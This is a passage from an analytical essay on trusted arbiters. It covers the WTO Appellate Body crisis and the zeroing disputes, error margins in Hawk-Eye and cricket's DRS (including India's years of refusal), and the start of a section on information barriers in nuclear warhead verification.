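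Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes other failures. The EU did not comply for years in disputes over bananas and hormones, despite retaliation. Antigua won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights after a dispute about internet gambling, but never found a way to use it against so large a country. These are a few cases among hundreds, and states probably complied in most of them. But the record looks much the same whether a complaining government gave up on getting a ruling enforced or got what it wanted, so any single compliance rate is suspect.

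### Zeroing

The dispute that did most to turn the US government against the Appellate Body began over how to calculate the margin of dumping. A company is "dumping" if it sells a product abroad for less than it charges at home. The margin is the difference between the two prices, and WTO rules let the importing country add a duty to make it up.

Suppose a steelmaker in Belmar charges $500 a tonne at home and sends four shipments of equal size to Arden:

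| Shipment | Price per tonne in Arden | Home price minus export price | The same, with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $450 | $50 | $50 |
| Second | $480 | $20 | $20 |
| Third | $520 | −$20 | $0 |
| Fourth | $550 | −$50 | $0 |
| Total | $2,000 | $0 | $70 |

If Arden's officials count every shipment, the differences cancel out and there is no dumping. If they replace each negative difference with zero, the margin is 70 divided by 2,000, or 3.5%. An investigation has to end if the margin is below 2%, so in this example Arden can impose a duty only if it uses zeroing. If the steelmaker raised all four export prices by $10, it would charge more on average in Arden than at home, but zeroing would still give a margin of about 2.5%.

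American officials had a serious argument for zeroing. They said that a cheap shipment takes business from an American mill, and that a later, more expensive sale to another customer doesn't give it back. Averaging the two prices would let an exporter hide the cheap sale. Exporting countries replied that the dumping margin has to be calculated for the product as a whole, which officials can't do if they ignore the higher-priced sales.

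The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement doesn't mention zeroing by name, but Article 17.6(ii) contains an unusual instruction to panels. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must uphold a national authority's decision that rests on one of them. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) cites the United States' account that negotiators added this instruction in the closing days of the talks because they knew they had left some questions unresolved.

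The Appellate Body first condemned zeroing in 2001, in a case that India brought against the European Communities over bed linen. Pahis cites six further rulings on American calculations between 2004 and 2009, all of which went against the United States on zeroing. Each time, the judges applied the customary rules for interpreting treaties, and they repeatedly concluded that the agreement allowed only one reading, so the instruction to defer did not apply.

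Some panels disagreed with the earlier rulings. One, in a dispute over Mexican steel, knowingly departed from them and accepted a form of zeroing. The Appellate Body reversed it in 2008 and said that the same legal question should get the same answer in a later case unless there were "cogent reasons" to decide differently. In the American view, the judges had read a ban on zeroing into an agreement that didn't contain one, and had then made it binding in future cases. Congress had never approved such a ban.

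The judges also had a reason for what they did. Exporters can't plan if the legality of the same formula depends on who sits on the panel, and governments had set up the appeal stage partly to make rulings consistent. Consistency is a reason to keep following an answer once someone has chosen it, but it doesn't show that the text allowed only that answer. The disagreement among panels suggests that the text allowed more than one.

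### The American case and the replies

The US Trade Representative set out the full complaint in a February 2020 report. Suarez lists six objections. Two concern procedure: the Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline, and its members kept hearing cases after their terms had expired. The other four concern the judges' power. According to the United States, the judges reviewed panels' findings of fact, gave opinions on questions they didn't need to answer, treated their past decisions as close to binding, and added to or reduced what governments had agreed. The Japanese trade ministry, METI, includes the review of WTO members' domestic law in its summary of the American concerns.

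These complaints reinforce one another. The main example in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) is a system that departs from the agreed text and then treats its own interpretation as precedent. Governments could correct a bad reading by rewriting the treaty, but they would need the agreement of the states that had gained from that reading.

In October 2026 the United States put forward 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Because the list comes from a losing litigant, we don't know how many of the examples a disinterested lawyer would accept, but it gives other governments specific claims to answer. The United States also said that these breaches had harmed other members' interests as well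 as its own, so its complaint was that the judges had exceeded their mandate, not that they had favoured anyone.

Other members mostly answer that the dispute over reform does not justify keeping the court closed. Colombia, speaking for the group that wants to fill the seats, says the rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise. *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that members lost guaranteed access to binding two-stage rulings on 11 December 2019. Suarez adds that Washington has described its grievances thoroughly but has not proposed concrete solutions.

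In 2019, David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day limit and specified that rulings create no binding precedent. The United States rejected it. Its officials argued that the existing rules already covered most of this, and that nobody had explained why the judges felt free to ignore them. This is a fair point, because repeating a rule doesn't enforce it. But the United States would be more persuasive if it offered a remedy of its own. Its July 2023 paper contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026).

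Later events lend the American position some support. In 2022, arbitrators working outside the Appellate Body heard a dispute between the EU and Colombia about duties on frozen fries. They gave the neglected instruction real effect and accepted a Colombian interpretation as permissible. Howse, who does not favor the American blockade, thinks they arguably handled this point better than the original Appellate Body. They also finished in 74 days, with an award of 39 pages before annexes. They had far fewer cases to hear than the Appellate Body, which made speed easier, but the deadline could evidently be met.

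### One member's veto over the judges

The founders of the WTO removed the losing government's veto over rulings, so a ruling is adopted if even one government, such as the winner, wants it. They still let any government present at the meeting block the appointment of a judge by objecting.

This seemed a formality for two decades, until the United States announced on 11 May 2016 that it would not support a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member. *The MPIA* (Van Luchene, 2022) reports that American officials disliked the approach in some of the appeals Chang had heard, and said that he had spent hearings on issues that neither side had raised. Fifteen WTO members, including China, the EU, India and Brazil, warned that a refusal based on particular cases could undermine confidence in the system. Most of them also objected that nobody could attribute a ruling to an individual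 member of a body that decides collectively.

Whatever the merits of Chang's questions, the United States had blocked his reappointment because it disliked his decisions. The Appellate Body was therefore less independent than the near-automatic adoption of its rulings suggested. Judges who wanted another term at the European Court of Human Rights once had to please one government, but an Appellate Body member who wanted one had to avoid offending any of the WTO's more than 160 members.

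The Trump administration then blocked all new appointments, and in December 2019 the number of Appellate Body members fell below the three needed to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued the block. Some trade lawyers proposed that other governments outvote the United States, since the WTO's founding agreement allows votes on other matters. But the dispute rules require consensus, and most governments were wary of running the organisation over the objections of its largest economy.

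On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing new judges for its Appellate Body. The United States refused, saying it could not accept the body operating fully while reform talks continued. More than 25 members then spoke in support of the proposal.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

WTO members can still appeal a panel's report even though the Appellate Body has no judges. Under the dispute rules, members can't adopt the report until the appeal is over, and the appeal can't be completed without judges. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by filing a notice of appeal, which lawyers call "appealing into the void". This gives every member the veto that GATT's members had, which the appeal procedure was meant to replace.

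The United States used it on 23 February 2026 in the clean-energy case. It had not disputed that the tax credits broke the rules Naidu lists, and its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals. The panel found that American ministers and senators had promoted the credits on economic grounds. Projects that used foreign steel still qualified for the basic credit, which is hard to reconcile with a moral objection to that steel. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, whom Naidu quotes, thinks the administration chose a losing argument to avoid defending President Biden's climate policy.

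A day after filing the appeal, the United States blocked for the 95th time the proposal to fill the Appellate Body. Kanth reports that China praised the panel and said it was disappointed by the appeal. American officials called the ruling a missed opportunity to deal with China's own industrial policies. The EU said the ruling showed why the WTO needed an appeal stage.

A copy of Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body* counts 32 rulings appealed into the void by April 2025. At least three more have followed, bringing the total to at least 35. The EU appealed a ruling over Indonesian biodiesel in September 2025, the EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on steel that November, and the United States appealed another ruling in February. Stewart (2020), in *WTO Dispute Settlement Body Meeting of October 26, 2020*, records an earlier US appeal into the void, against a ruling on its tariffs on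 Chinese goods.

According to Third World Network, which follows trade talks for developing countries, Indonesia sharply criticized the EU's biodiesel appeal as contrary to the EU's commitment to binding rulings. The EU answered that it had repeatedly invited Indonesia to join a substitute appeal system. China has also filed an appeal that no one can hear, after losing a complaint about American tariffs on solar panels.

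Some governments that lose a case don't need to appeal, because the winner agrees to wait before the ruling becomes binding. In April 2023, a panel ruled for Taiwan against India over tariffs on technology goods. Third World Network reports that the two had already obtained eight delays when they asked for another, until October 2026. China and Türkiye are also delaying a July 2026 ruling on electric cars. Neither ruling is binding yet, but both are still useful to the parties as a starting point for bargaining.

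#### The interim arrangement

The substitute is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in April 2020 with 19 members, counting the EU as one, including China, Brazil, Canada and Australia. Pahis lists seven later members, including Japan, and the United Kingdom joined in 2025. Members promise to take appeals in disputes with one another to three arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. WTO rules already allowed arbitration by mutual agreement, so the founders didn't need American consent.

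The arrangement has heard few cases. Its first award, in December 2022, concerned frozen fries. Its second, in July 2025, went largely against China in a dispute with the EU over Chinese court orders in patent cases. Costa Rica lost to Mexico over avocados and accepted the panel's report without an appeal. Türkiye isn't a member, but it agreed with the EU on a one-off arbitration about medicines. They also agreed that if both of their pending disputes went to appeal, former Appellate Body members would hold the majority on one bench and arbitrators from the interim list would hold it on the other.

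China's role is relevant to acceptance because it helped set up an arbiter, agreed in advance to be bound by its rulings, and has since lost a case there to a major rival. The arrangement can't provide binding arbitration in disputes with the United States, which has not joined.

#### Making panel reports final

WTO members could also end appeals into the void by abolishing appeals altogether. At a session on 27 October 2026, they discussed making panel reports final. Brazil has asked for a smaller first step, a political commitment not to appeal into the void. If panel reports were final, the losing side would get a quick and binding answer, but nobody could correct a panel that got the law wrong. Different panels could also give different answers about the same formula, as they did over zeroing.

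Nobody expects a quick decision. Trade β Blog found no reported movement on any part of dispute settlement reform since December 2024, the deadline ministers set in 2022. In May 2026 a new chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil, signalled that he wanted to restart the talks (Kanth, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*, 2026). By September, members had agreed that they first needed to relearn the system's history. In October, the United States objected to the chair summarising members' positions (Trade β Blog, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, 2026).

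### Bias, discretion or a dislike of losing

There is little sign that the Appellate Body was biased against the United States. Its first ruling against zeroing went against Europe, and it treated the American version no more harshly. The United States has faced more complaints than any other member, but it is a huge market whose politics, in Comerma's account, favour lobbying by individual industries and unilateral trade measures. Suarez puts the American success rate at 91%, without making clear whether this covers the cases the United States defended as well as those it brought. Complainants choose cases they expect to win, so a high success rate in the cases it brought wouldn't prove fairness. Nobody can compare how often members are wrongly condemned, because there is no agreed way to establish the correct reading of a disputed treaty. However, the United States barely mentions bias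 in its criticism of the Appellate Body, which would be strange if the judges were prejudiced against it.

Excess discretion explains much more. It fits the zeroing rulings, the disagreement among panels and the fries award, and it accounts for a grievance shared by American administrations of both parties. It also fits how the United States behaved for years. After losing over zeroing, it protested, but in 2012 it dropped the method from most of its calculations, which a state that merely hated losing would have had little reason to do.

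The United States probably appealed in February 2026 because appealing had almost no downside, while accepting the ruling would have meant giving up a subsidy or facing Chinese retaliation. Judicial discretion doesn't explain the appeal. The Appellate Body had no part in the case, the United States conceded the breach, and the panel rejected a weak defence on the facts of how Congress had designed the credits. If the United States objected only to judges who invent rules, it could have accepted this ruling. It could reply that it won't be bound by any part of a system it considers broken, but it still takes part in panels and files status reports on old defeats.

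The EU and China have used the same escape, so the United States is not alone in disliking defeat, but only the United States closed the court for everyone else. Naidu argues that only a state with enormous financial power can run illegal subsidies on this scale and absorb the consequences. That is true of the subsidies, but any member can appeal into the void, as Indonesia has. The consequences differ, because a small exporter that ignores a ruling has more to fear from the EU's tariffs than the United States has from Antigua's copyright policy.

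The growth of China probably explains the timing of the American blockade better than judicial discretion or American defeats do. The United States had complained about zeroing for more than a decade before it stopped all appointments. By then it had concluded that WTO rules didn't restrain Chinese subsidies and state-owned companies, and it kept losing cases under the same rules over the duties it used in response. Comerma calls this the erosion of the political bargain behind the trade system, and presents it as one of three rival diagnoses, with judicial overreach and failures of governance within the WTO. The three are compatible, because overreach gave the United States a grievance, disappointment over China made the court seem less worth keeping, and the consensus rule let the United States block appointments without persuading any other member.

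Howse suggests a new appeal tribunal that the United States could accept case by case, or with reservations for matters such as national security. Many states already treat the International Court of Justice this way. The tribunal would free the other members from the American veto, but a state that can choose its cases will tend to withhold those it expects to lose. Under this arrangement, China could still have complained about the clean-energy credits, and the United States could have declined to let the tribunal hear the appeal.

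## Error margins and challenges in sports officiating technology

Errors are easier to count in tennis than at the WTO, because the ball either touched the line or missed it, and engineers can check test shots with a high-speed camera. Sports bodies therefore know a good deal about how often their technical arbiters are wrong, and they have had to decide how to handle the remaining errors. Some of their solutions caused little trouble, but India's cricket board resisted one for eight years.

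### From cameras to a picture

Hawk-Eye, the best-known ball-tracking system, comes from a British company that Sony owns. According to Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016), up to ten cameras film a tennis court, and software finds the centre of the ball in each picture. A single picture gives the ball's direction from the camera but not its distance, so the software combines pictures from several cameras in known positions to locate the ball in three dimensions. It does this for every frame, joins the positions into a path, and calculates which patch of ground the ball touched.

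Much of that path is an estimate. A serve at 150 miles an hour travels about 67 metres in a second. Madeley's *Calibrating Hawk-Eye* gives a rate of 300 pictures a second for cricket, and a camera working at that rate would record the serve only once every 22 centimetres. The Conversation's *A Hawk-Eye for detail* explains that the system also locates the bounce on its own map of the court instead of measuring it against the painted line. Any error in the map therefore adds to the error in the path.

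The animation shown to spectators hides this uncertainty, because the ball leaves a sharp-edged print beside a perfectly straight line. In *You cannot be serious!*, a 2008 paper, the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans objected that a real tennis ball is furry and that a line painted on grass has no edge that anyone could locate to the millimetre. They thought tennis should use the system, but wanted each call to come with an error bar or a percentage.

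In the 2007 Wimbledon final, a line judge called one of Rafael Nadal's shots out. Nadal challenged the call, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by 1 mm. His opponent, Roger Federer, asked the umpire to turn the system off, but the umpire refused. The company that makes Hawk-Eye later wrote that the ball was likely in by 1 mm, but that it couldn't prove this conclusively.

Earlier that year, in Dubai, Nadal had lost such a call. Hawk-Eye showed that a shot by Mikhail Youzhny had touched the line, although Nadal, the umpire and Youzhny all thought it was out. Nadal pointed to the mark on the court, but the umpire had to accept the system's ruling. The mark was weaker evidence than it looked, because a mark on a hard court can be smaller than the area the ball touched. According to *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), the ELC Authorisation Body's rulebook for testing such systems, this happens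 because the ball may not press hard enough to leave a mark until some time after it lands.

### How sure is a call of two millimetres?

In 2008 Hawk-Eye gave its average error as 3.6 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average, or 4.5 mm. If the system shows a ball 2 mm out, the ball touched the line only if the system placed it at least 2 mm, or 0.44 standard deviations, too far out. The chance of an error at least that large in that direction is about 33%, so there is about a 33% chance that the ball was in.

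This calculation assumes that the system is as likely to err inwards as outwards, that before the reading the ball was equally likely to have landed anywhere near the edge, and that the average error is the same for every kind of shot. The last assumption is probably wrong. Collins and Evans expected larger errors along the ball's direction of travel, which would make fast shots near the baseline harder to call. A player who hit harder than their opponent would then have more good shots called out and more bad ones called in.

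Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 2.6 mm in tests in 2006, and Burges Salmon's *Fault or future*, a law firm's article, cites 2.2 mm for the system at Wimbledon in 2025. On the same assumptions, the chance that a ball shown out had in fact touched the line is:

| Ball shown out by | Average error 3.6 mm | Average error 2.6 mm | Average error 2.2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 38% | 36% |
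| 2 mm | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Better cameras have made a large difference to calls of 5 mm and very little to calls of 1 mm.

Hawk-Eye's inventor, Paul Hawkins, disputed the Cardiff analysis, according to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?*. He replied that the errors aren't normally distributed and that the system had made the right call every time in tests. The company didn't publish the actual distribution. A different distribution wouldn't necessarily make close calls much more reliable. If errors were spread evenly between 0 and 7.2 mm, the average would still be 3.6 mm, and a ball shown 2 mm out would have a 36% chance of being in. The chance would be much lower only if most errors were far smaller than the average and a few were far larger.

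Whether the second reply is convincing depends on which calls counted as correct. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, about a tenth of which landed within 5 mm of the line's edge. The ITF allowed a wrong call on those balls as long as the measured position was no more than 10 mm off. A system could therefore have a perfect record under the ITF's rules and still get some of the closest calls wrong.

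The 2026 rules for the highest grade of system are similar. The average error on any line must not exceed 5 mm, no single error may exceed 10 mm, and every call must be right unless the ball lands within 5 mm of the line's edge. The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists four companies with systems at that grade. Testers compare the system's results with footage from a high-speed camera, which shows where the ball landed. In the first laboratory test of Hawk-Eye, in 2004, the camera stood a centimetre above the court and took 2,000 pictures a second, according to the ITF's *Line Calling* (2021).

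A system can also lose its approval. The company must give at least two weeks' notice of most changes that might affect performance, and three unresolved failures, or "strikes", lead to the system's suspension. In the checks before a tournament, an official chooses the test locations, and the person running the high-speed camera shouldn't have direct contact with the person running the system. The company can appeal to a panel that excludes members of the committee that grades the top systems.

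Collins and Evans also considered making the system's output the definition of "in". Cricket already has a similar rule: a ball that brushes the stumps, the three wooden posts behind the batter, doesn't count unless it dislodges one of the small bails resting on top. People don't treat it as a measurement error when the bails stay on. Governments could likewise write a treaty that bans any tremor above a set magnitude at named stations, instead of any explosion above a set yield. This would have ended the argument over Soviet yields, but because of the difference in rock, the Soviet Union would have had to test smaller bombs than the United States. A definition ends disputes about error only if the parties accept the advantages it gives each of them.

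### India's eight-year refusal

Ball tracking is harder in cricket than in tennis. When the ball hits a batter's leg, the umpire may have to decide whether it would otherwise have hit the stumps. If so, the batter can be out "leg before wicket", or lbw. The system estimates this by tracking the ball from its bounce to the leg and extending the curve. In interviews that Collins and Evans quote, Hawkins said the system needed one to two feet of flight after the bounce. He put its accuracy at about 5 mm in most cases and 20 mm in the hardest.

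The Decision Review System (DRS) lets a team challenge an umpire's decision and have an off-field umpire check it with tracking and other aids. Its first trial, during India's 2008 tour of Sri Lanka, was a discouraging introduction. Sri Lanka made 11 successful challenges and India made one, according to ESPNcricinfo's *Cricket's football*. If each success had been equally likely to go to either team, a split at least this uneven would happen less than one time in 150. This doesn't mean that the technology favoured Sri Lanka, because a challenge succeeds only if the umpire has made a mistake and the team recognises it, and India may simply have chosen its challenges badly.

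The Board of Control for Cricket in India (BCCI) then refused to use the system in matches against individual countries. In a 2011 letter to the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's world body, the BCCI said that a presentation by Hawk-Eye had not convinced it, and that the supplier itself had felt "a leap of faith" was necessary. Shashank Manohar, a former president of the board, described tracking as "someone else's imagination versus the umpire's imagination", The Hindu reported. N. Srinivasan, another president, doubted that the cameras were in the right places to give a foolproof answer, according to NDTV Sports' *DRS has to be totally error-free*.

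The BCCI (2011) rejected ball tracking, the one tool whose lbw findings nobody could check against what happened, but was willing to use infra-red cameras and microphones, which help to show whether the ball touched the bat. It also had reason to doubt the early checks on the system. ESPNcricinfo reported the ICC as saying it had done only "basic manual testing" before the 2008 launch.

The BCCI also made a weaker argument, based on a decision at the 2011 World Cup, where India had to use the system. An umpire let England's Ian Bell stay in against India after the ball struck him more than 2.5 metres from the stumps, a distance at which the rules limited how far umpires could rely on a projection. The BCCI said that having such a rule was an admission that the system was unreliable. But the makers of any instrument should state where it stops working well, and a system with no stated limits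 would deserve more suspicion. The CTBTO, for example, gives a detection threshold for nuclear tests.

In June 2011 the ICC agreed on a compromise that made the infra-red cameras compulsory and let the two teams in each series decide whether to use ball tracking. The cameras then performed badly in England. NDTV Sports' *How BCCI got ICC to make DRS optional* recounts how the BCCI showed the other boards a selection of the failures and persuaded them to make the whole system optional.

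The ICC next commissioned Ed Rosten, a computer-vision expert at Cambridge, to test the tracking independently. He checked the results from a recent series and found that they agreed with his own 100% of the time. In June 2012 the chief executives of the national boards recommended using the system everywhere. Within hours, the BCCI repeated in *DRS discussed at ICC meeting* (2012) that the system was "not foolproof" and that the boards in each series should decide whether to use it. The ICC's executive board never voted on the recommendation. Wally Edwards, the chairman of Cricket Australia, said in NDTV Sports' *Research on Decision Review not shown to ICC* (2012) that nobody had shown the executive board Rosten's research. He said other members were sceptical too and that such boards rarely held votes. Like the United States at the WTO, India could block a change without persuading a majority.

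#### What changed by 2016

The next round of testing began in September 2014, when the ICC met with engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *How India learnt to stop worrying and (sort of) love the DRS* (Ugra, 2016) describes the role of Anil Kumble, a trained mechanical engineer who had captained India in the 2008 series and by then led the ICC's cricket committee. The MIT team designed a swinging arm that brushed a ball against a bat, to test the tools that detect faint contact by sound, and a frame to test the ball tracking.

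The frame let engineers check Hawk-Eye's projections. Gollapudi (2016), in *We're looking for some direction on how DRS is to be used*, reports that bowlers and a bowling machine sent 150 to 200 balls through it at Winchester in April 2016. With no batter in the way, lasers recorded exactly where each ball passed the stumps. The engineers compared this with Hawk-Eye's projected path, so neither the maker nor the BCCI had to rely on the other's word about where the ball would have gone.

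Ugra reports that the tracking cameras had also improved, from 75 pictures a second in 2011 to 340 in 2016. At 80 miles an hour, a ball travels about 48 cm between pictures at 75 a second and 11 cm at 340. If it travelled 60 cm between the bounce and the leg, each camera would have caught it only once or twice in 2011, but five or six times in 2016. India's worry about short projections had therefore been reasonable.

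In October 2016 the BCCI agreed to try the system in a series against England. BCCI's *Green light for DRS in Ind-Eng Test series* (2016) lists improvements including faster cameras and a new tool for determining the moment of impact, which limited the operator's freedom to set it by hand. The system also now stored every picture, so an operator who forgot to start the tracking could go back. The board's president, Anurag Thakur, was pleased that Hawk-Eye had adopted "all the recommendations made by BCCI". India has used the system ever since.

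Better evidence of accuracy can't fully explain the BCCI's change of mind, because Rosten's perfect score had not persuaded it in 2012. By 2016 a respected Indian had helped to run the tests, and the supplier had dealt with the board's complaints one by one, which also let the board say it was accepting a different system from the one it had refused. By then Srinivasan was no longer in charge, and a younger team had few memories of 2008. A single case can't show which of these changes mattered most, but it suggests that a party may need some part in testing an arbiter, as well as a good result, before accepting it.

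Suspicion of the operators has outlasted the dispute. In 2024 Michael Vaughan, a former England captain, asked for a camera in the operators' van, and Hawkins answered that it already had cameras for quality control, according to Wisden's *Hawk-Eye inventor hits back at uneducated Michael Vaughan DRS comments*. England's national board, the ECB, sends independent technology experts to every match with player challenges, under its *DRS 2026* (2026).

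### Umpire's call

Cricket has an unusual rule for close lbw decisions. If the system projects that less than half of the ball would have hit the stumps, the off-field umpire leaves the original decision alone. This is called "umpire's call", and it means that the same projected path can produce opposite results:

| Projected path | Umpire had said "out" | Umpire had said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
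| Ball misses the stumps | Changed to not out | Stays not out |
| Less than half the ball hits | Stays out | Stays not out |
| At least half the ball hits | Stays out | Changed to out |

Ben Stokes, then England's captain, wanted to abolish umpire's call after a teammate was out on it in India in 2024. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps," he said in Wisden's *Hawkeye inventor*. Umpire's call saved Stokes himself in the next match. Hawkins thinks there would probably be no reason for the rule if cricket were starting from scratch.

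Measurement error can't fully explain the size of the margin. Umpire's call covers a band half a ball wide, or about 36 mm, while Hawkins's estimate of the error is 5 mm in most cases and 20 mm in the hardest. The rest of the margin protects the umpire's authority. Geoff Allardice, the ICC's general manager, told Gollapudi that a review starts from the umpire's decision and is a check on whether it was an error. The rule also limits how much the technology changes the game. Umpires have traditionally given batters the benefit of the doubt, and Collins and Evans warned that if the projections replaced umpires' judgement, many more batters would be out and matches could become much shorter.

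In *Bad Call*, a Cardiff University release about their later book, Collins praises cricket for recognising a "region of uncertainty" and supporting umpires instead of overruling them. WTO panels similarly owe deference to national authorities in anti-dumping cases, but unlike a cricket umpire, who belongs to neither team, the authority belongs to one of the governments in dispute.

### When the system was off at Wimbledon

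Wimbledon replaced all its line judges in 2025 with an automatic system that calls "out" through loudspeakers. On the first Sunday, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was one point from a 5–4 lead over Britain's Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball well beyond the baseline and the system made no call. The umpire stopped play, consulted an official and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

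The organisers said in a statement, quoted in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*, that operators had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake. The system missed three calls in one game. Nobody had told the umpire, who made the first two of those calls. The 2026 testing rules allow the best live systems no more than one missed or incorrect call in 12 hours of play, so this game had as many misses as the rules allow in 36 hours.

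None of this had to do with an average error of two or three millimetres. Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out, and she wondered whether he had not called it because Kartal was "local". There is no evidence that this was his reason, but a failure that helps the home player invites suspicion of bias. It would have been easier to dismiss if the rules had made clear who makes the call when the system does not. Wimbledon responded by stopping operators from switching off the tracking by hand. Two days later, the system called a fault in the middle of a rally because it had not reset after the serve.

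The players Emma Raducanu, Jack Draper and Belinda Bencic doubted the system's accuracy, but Taylor Fritz, who was playing when it called the false fault, still preferred it to human judges because it ended arguments. Whatever they thought of it, players could not refuse the system and could no longer challenge its calls.

The French Open still used human line judges in 2025 because its clay courts show where the ball landed. An umpire can walk over and inspect the mark, and so can a player who disagrees with the call. The mark may mislead them, since the ball can push aside clay it never touched and leave a print larger than the contact area. The mark is probably less accurate than a good tracking system, but both players can read it for themselves.

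At tennis tournaments that let players challenge calls, about 30% of challenges over a year were right, according to Wimbledon (2015). In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced challenges to umpires' calls on whether a pitch had passed through the strike zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it is wrong. In the spring 2025 trial, about 52% of challenges succeeded. Neither figure is the umpires' overall error rate, because players challenge only the calls they think are wrong. Limiting challenges also penalizes frivolous ones, much as the test-ban treaty lets its council charge a state that abuses the right to request an inspection.

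### Lines and fouls

Whether a ball crossed a line is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain, but a referee has to judge whether a football tackle was careless, and better cameras can only give a clearer view of it. Cardiff University's *Bad Call* reports a reanalysis of three seasons of the English Premier League, which found that goal-line technology made no real difference. There were so many wrong decisions on penalties, offsides and sendings-off that, in the researchers' view, different teams should have won the league and been relegated. The researchers had to judge many of the fouls themselves, so a different panel might have found different champions. But their main point, that the rare factual disputes were the easiest to automate and the least important, seems sound.

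In video refereeing, officials watch replays and advise the referee on harder decisions, but the referee still decides. Norway introduced it in 2023, and supporters protested by throwing fishcakes and tennis balls onto pitches. In early 2025, 19 of the 32 clubs in the top two men's divisions voted to recommend abolishing it. The national federation's assembly, where many smaller clubs also vote, kept it that March by 321 votes to 129. Supporters objected to long delays and to losing the immediate joy of a goal, not only to wrong decisions, so greater accuracy alone would not have satisfied them.

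In some sports, officials can turn part of a judgement into a measurement. Fujitsu built software for the International Gymnastics Federation that tracks a gymnast's body and measures its angles. The rulebook already defines many moves by their angles, so the software can compare the two and help judges decide whether a gymnast completed a move. People still give the scores. Similar software would have no standard for measuring compliance with a treaty that left "heavy weapons" undefined.

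### Why states are a harder case

Tennis tours can impose a system on every player who wants to compete. A player who rejects a line call loses the point, and one who walks off loses the match. Even the BCCI, which had more power than any player, had to use the review system at World Cups. No league organises relations between states, and a government that refuses an arbiter doesn't automatically forfeit the dispute. A government also has far more at stake in a dispute than a team has in an umpiring decision.

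Errors are easier to accept in sport because players face many calls. If a player has 100 close calls in a season and the system has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the player will usually suffer or benefit from between 4 and 16 errors, as will anyone else with as many close calls. Over several seasons, the good and bad luck will tend to even out, provided the system doesn't favour one style of play. A government that takes one border incident to an arbiter with the same error rate has a 10% chance of a wrong finding and may never have another case to make up for it.

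Sports officiating technology is also easier to test. Engineers can bowl 200 balls through a frame in a few days, but Arden and Belmar can't stage 200 mortar attacks to calibrate their microphones. Umpire's call depends on a first decision by someone neither team controls, whereas two states in a dispute often have only their own rival accounts. They would therefore have to agree beforehand what happens when the evidence falls inside the margin of error. A rule that such evidence always means "no violation" would favour the accused, so a state that expected to be the accuser would have good reason to object.

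## Who built the system and from what

India's cricket board doubted Hawk-Eye's accuracy, but it had no reason to think that the British company wanted India to lose. When one of two rival governments builds a device that both will rely on, the other has to consider that the builder may want it to lose. Arms-control engineers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s for a machine that only has to check whether a sealed container holds what its owner has declared, a much simpler job than an AI arbiter would have.

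### Two opposite fears

Suppose Arden promises to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads, and Belmar sends inspectors to check that the containers hold real ones. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, so a detector can help confirm that a warhead is real, but a detailed reading would also reveal something about its design. Arden, the host, fears that the detector will leak design secrets, while Belmar, the monitor, fears that Arden has rigged it to approve anything.

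Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, distinguishes certification from authentication. In certification, the host checks that the equipment is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the treaty allows. In authentication, the monitor checks that the readings are genuine. The two can conflict. Belmar would like to take the detector apart after the inspection, but by then it may contain warhead data, so Arden won't let it leave.

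Buying from a neutral shop doesn't solve this. Brotz treats a device as belonging to the last party that had sole control of it. If Arden buys an ordinary detector and keeps it in a locked room until the inspectors arrive, Belmar should regard it as Arden's.

Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that performance tests will not find a "hidden switch", a backdoor in the equipment.

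### Red and green lights

Engineers dealt with the host's fear by designing the information barrier, a closed system that takes the full reading, compares it with limits the parties agreed on, and displays only pass or fail.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system under the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to monitor material that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists the three questions their experts settled on: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum.

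A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov later built a prototype called the AVNG. *Testing the AVNG* reports that the prototype's lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. A container with 3 kg at a ratio of 0.06 and one with 5 kg at 0.04 would both produce three green lights, so inspectors couldn't tell them apart. A plain lump of plutonium that met the thresholds would also produce three green lights, so the AVNG couldn't prove that a container held a warhead, though it was good enough for monitoring material.

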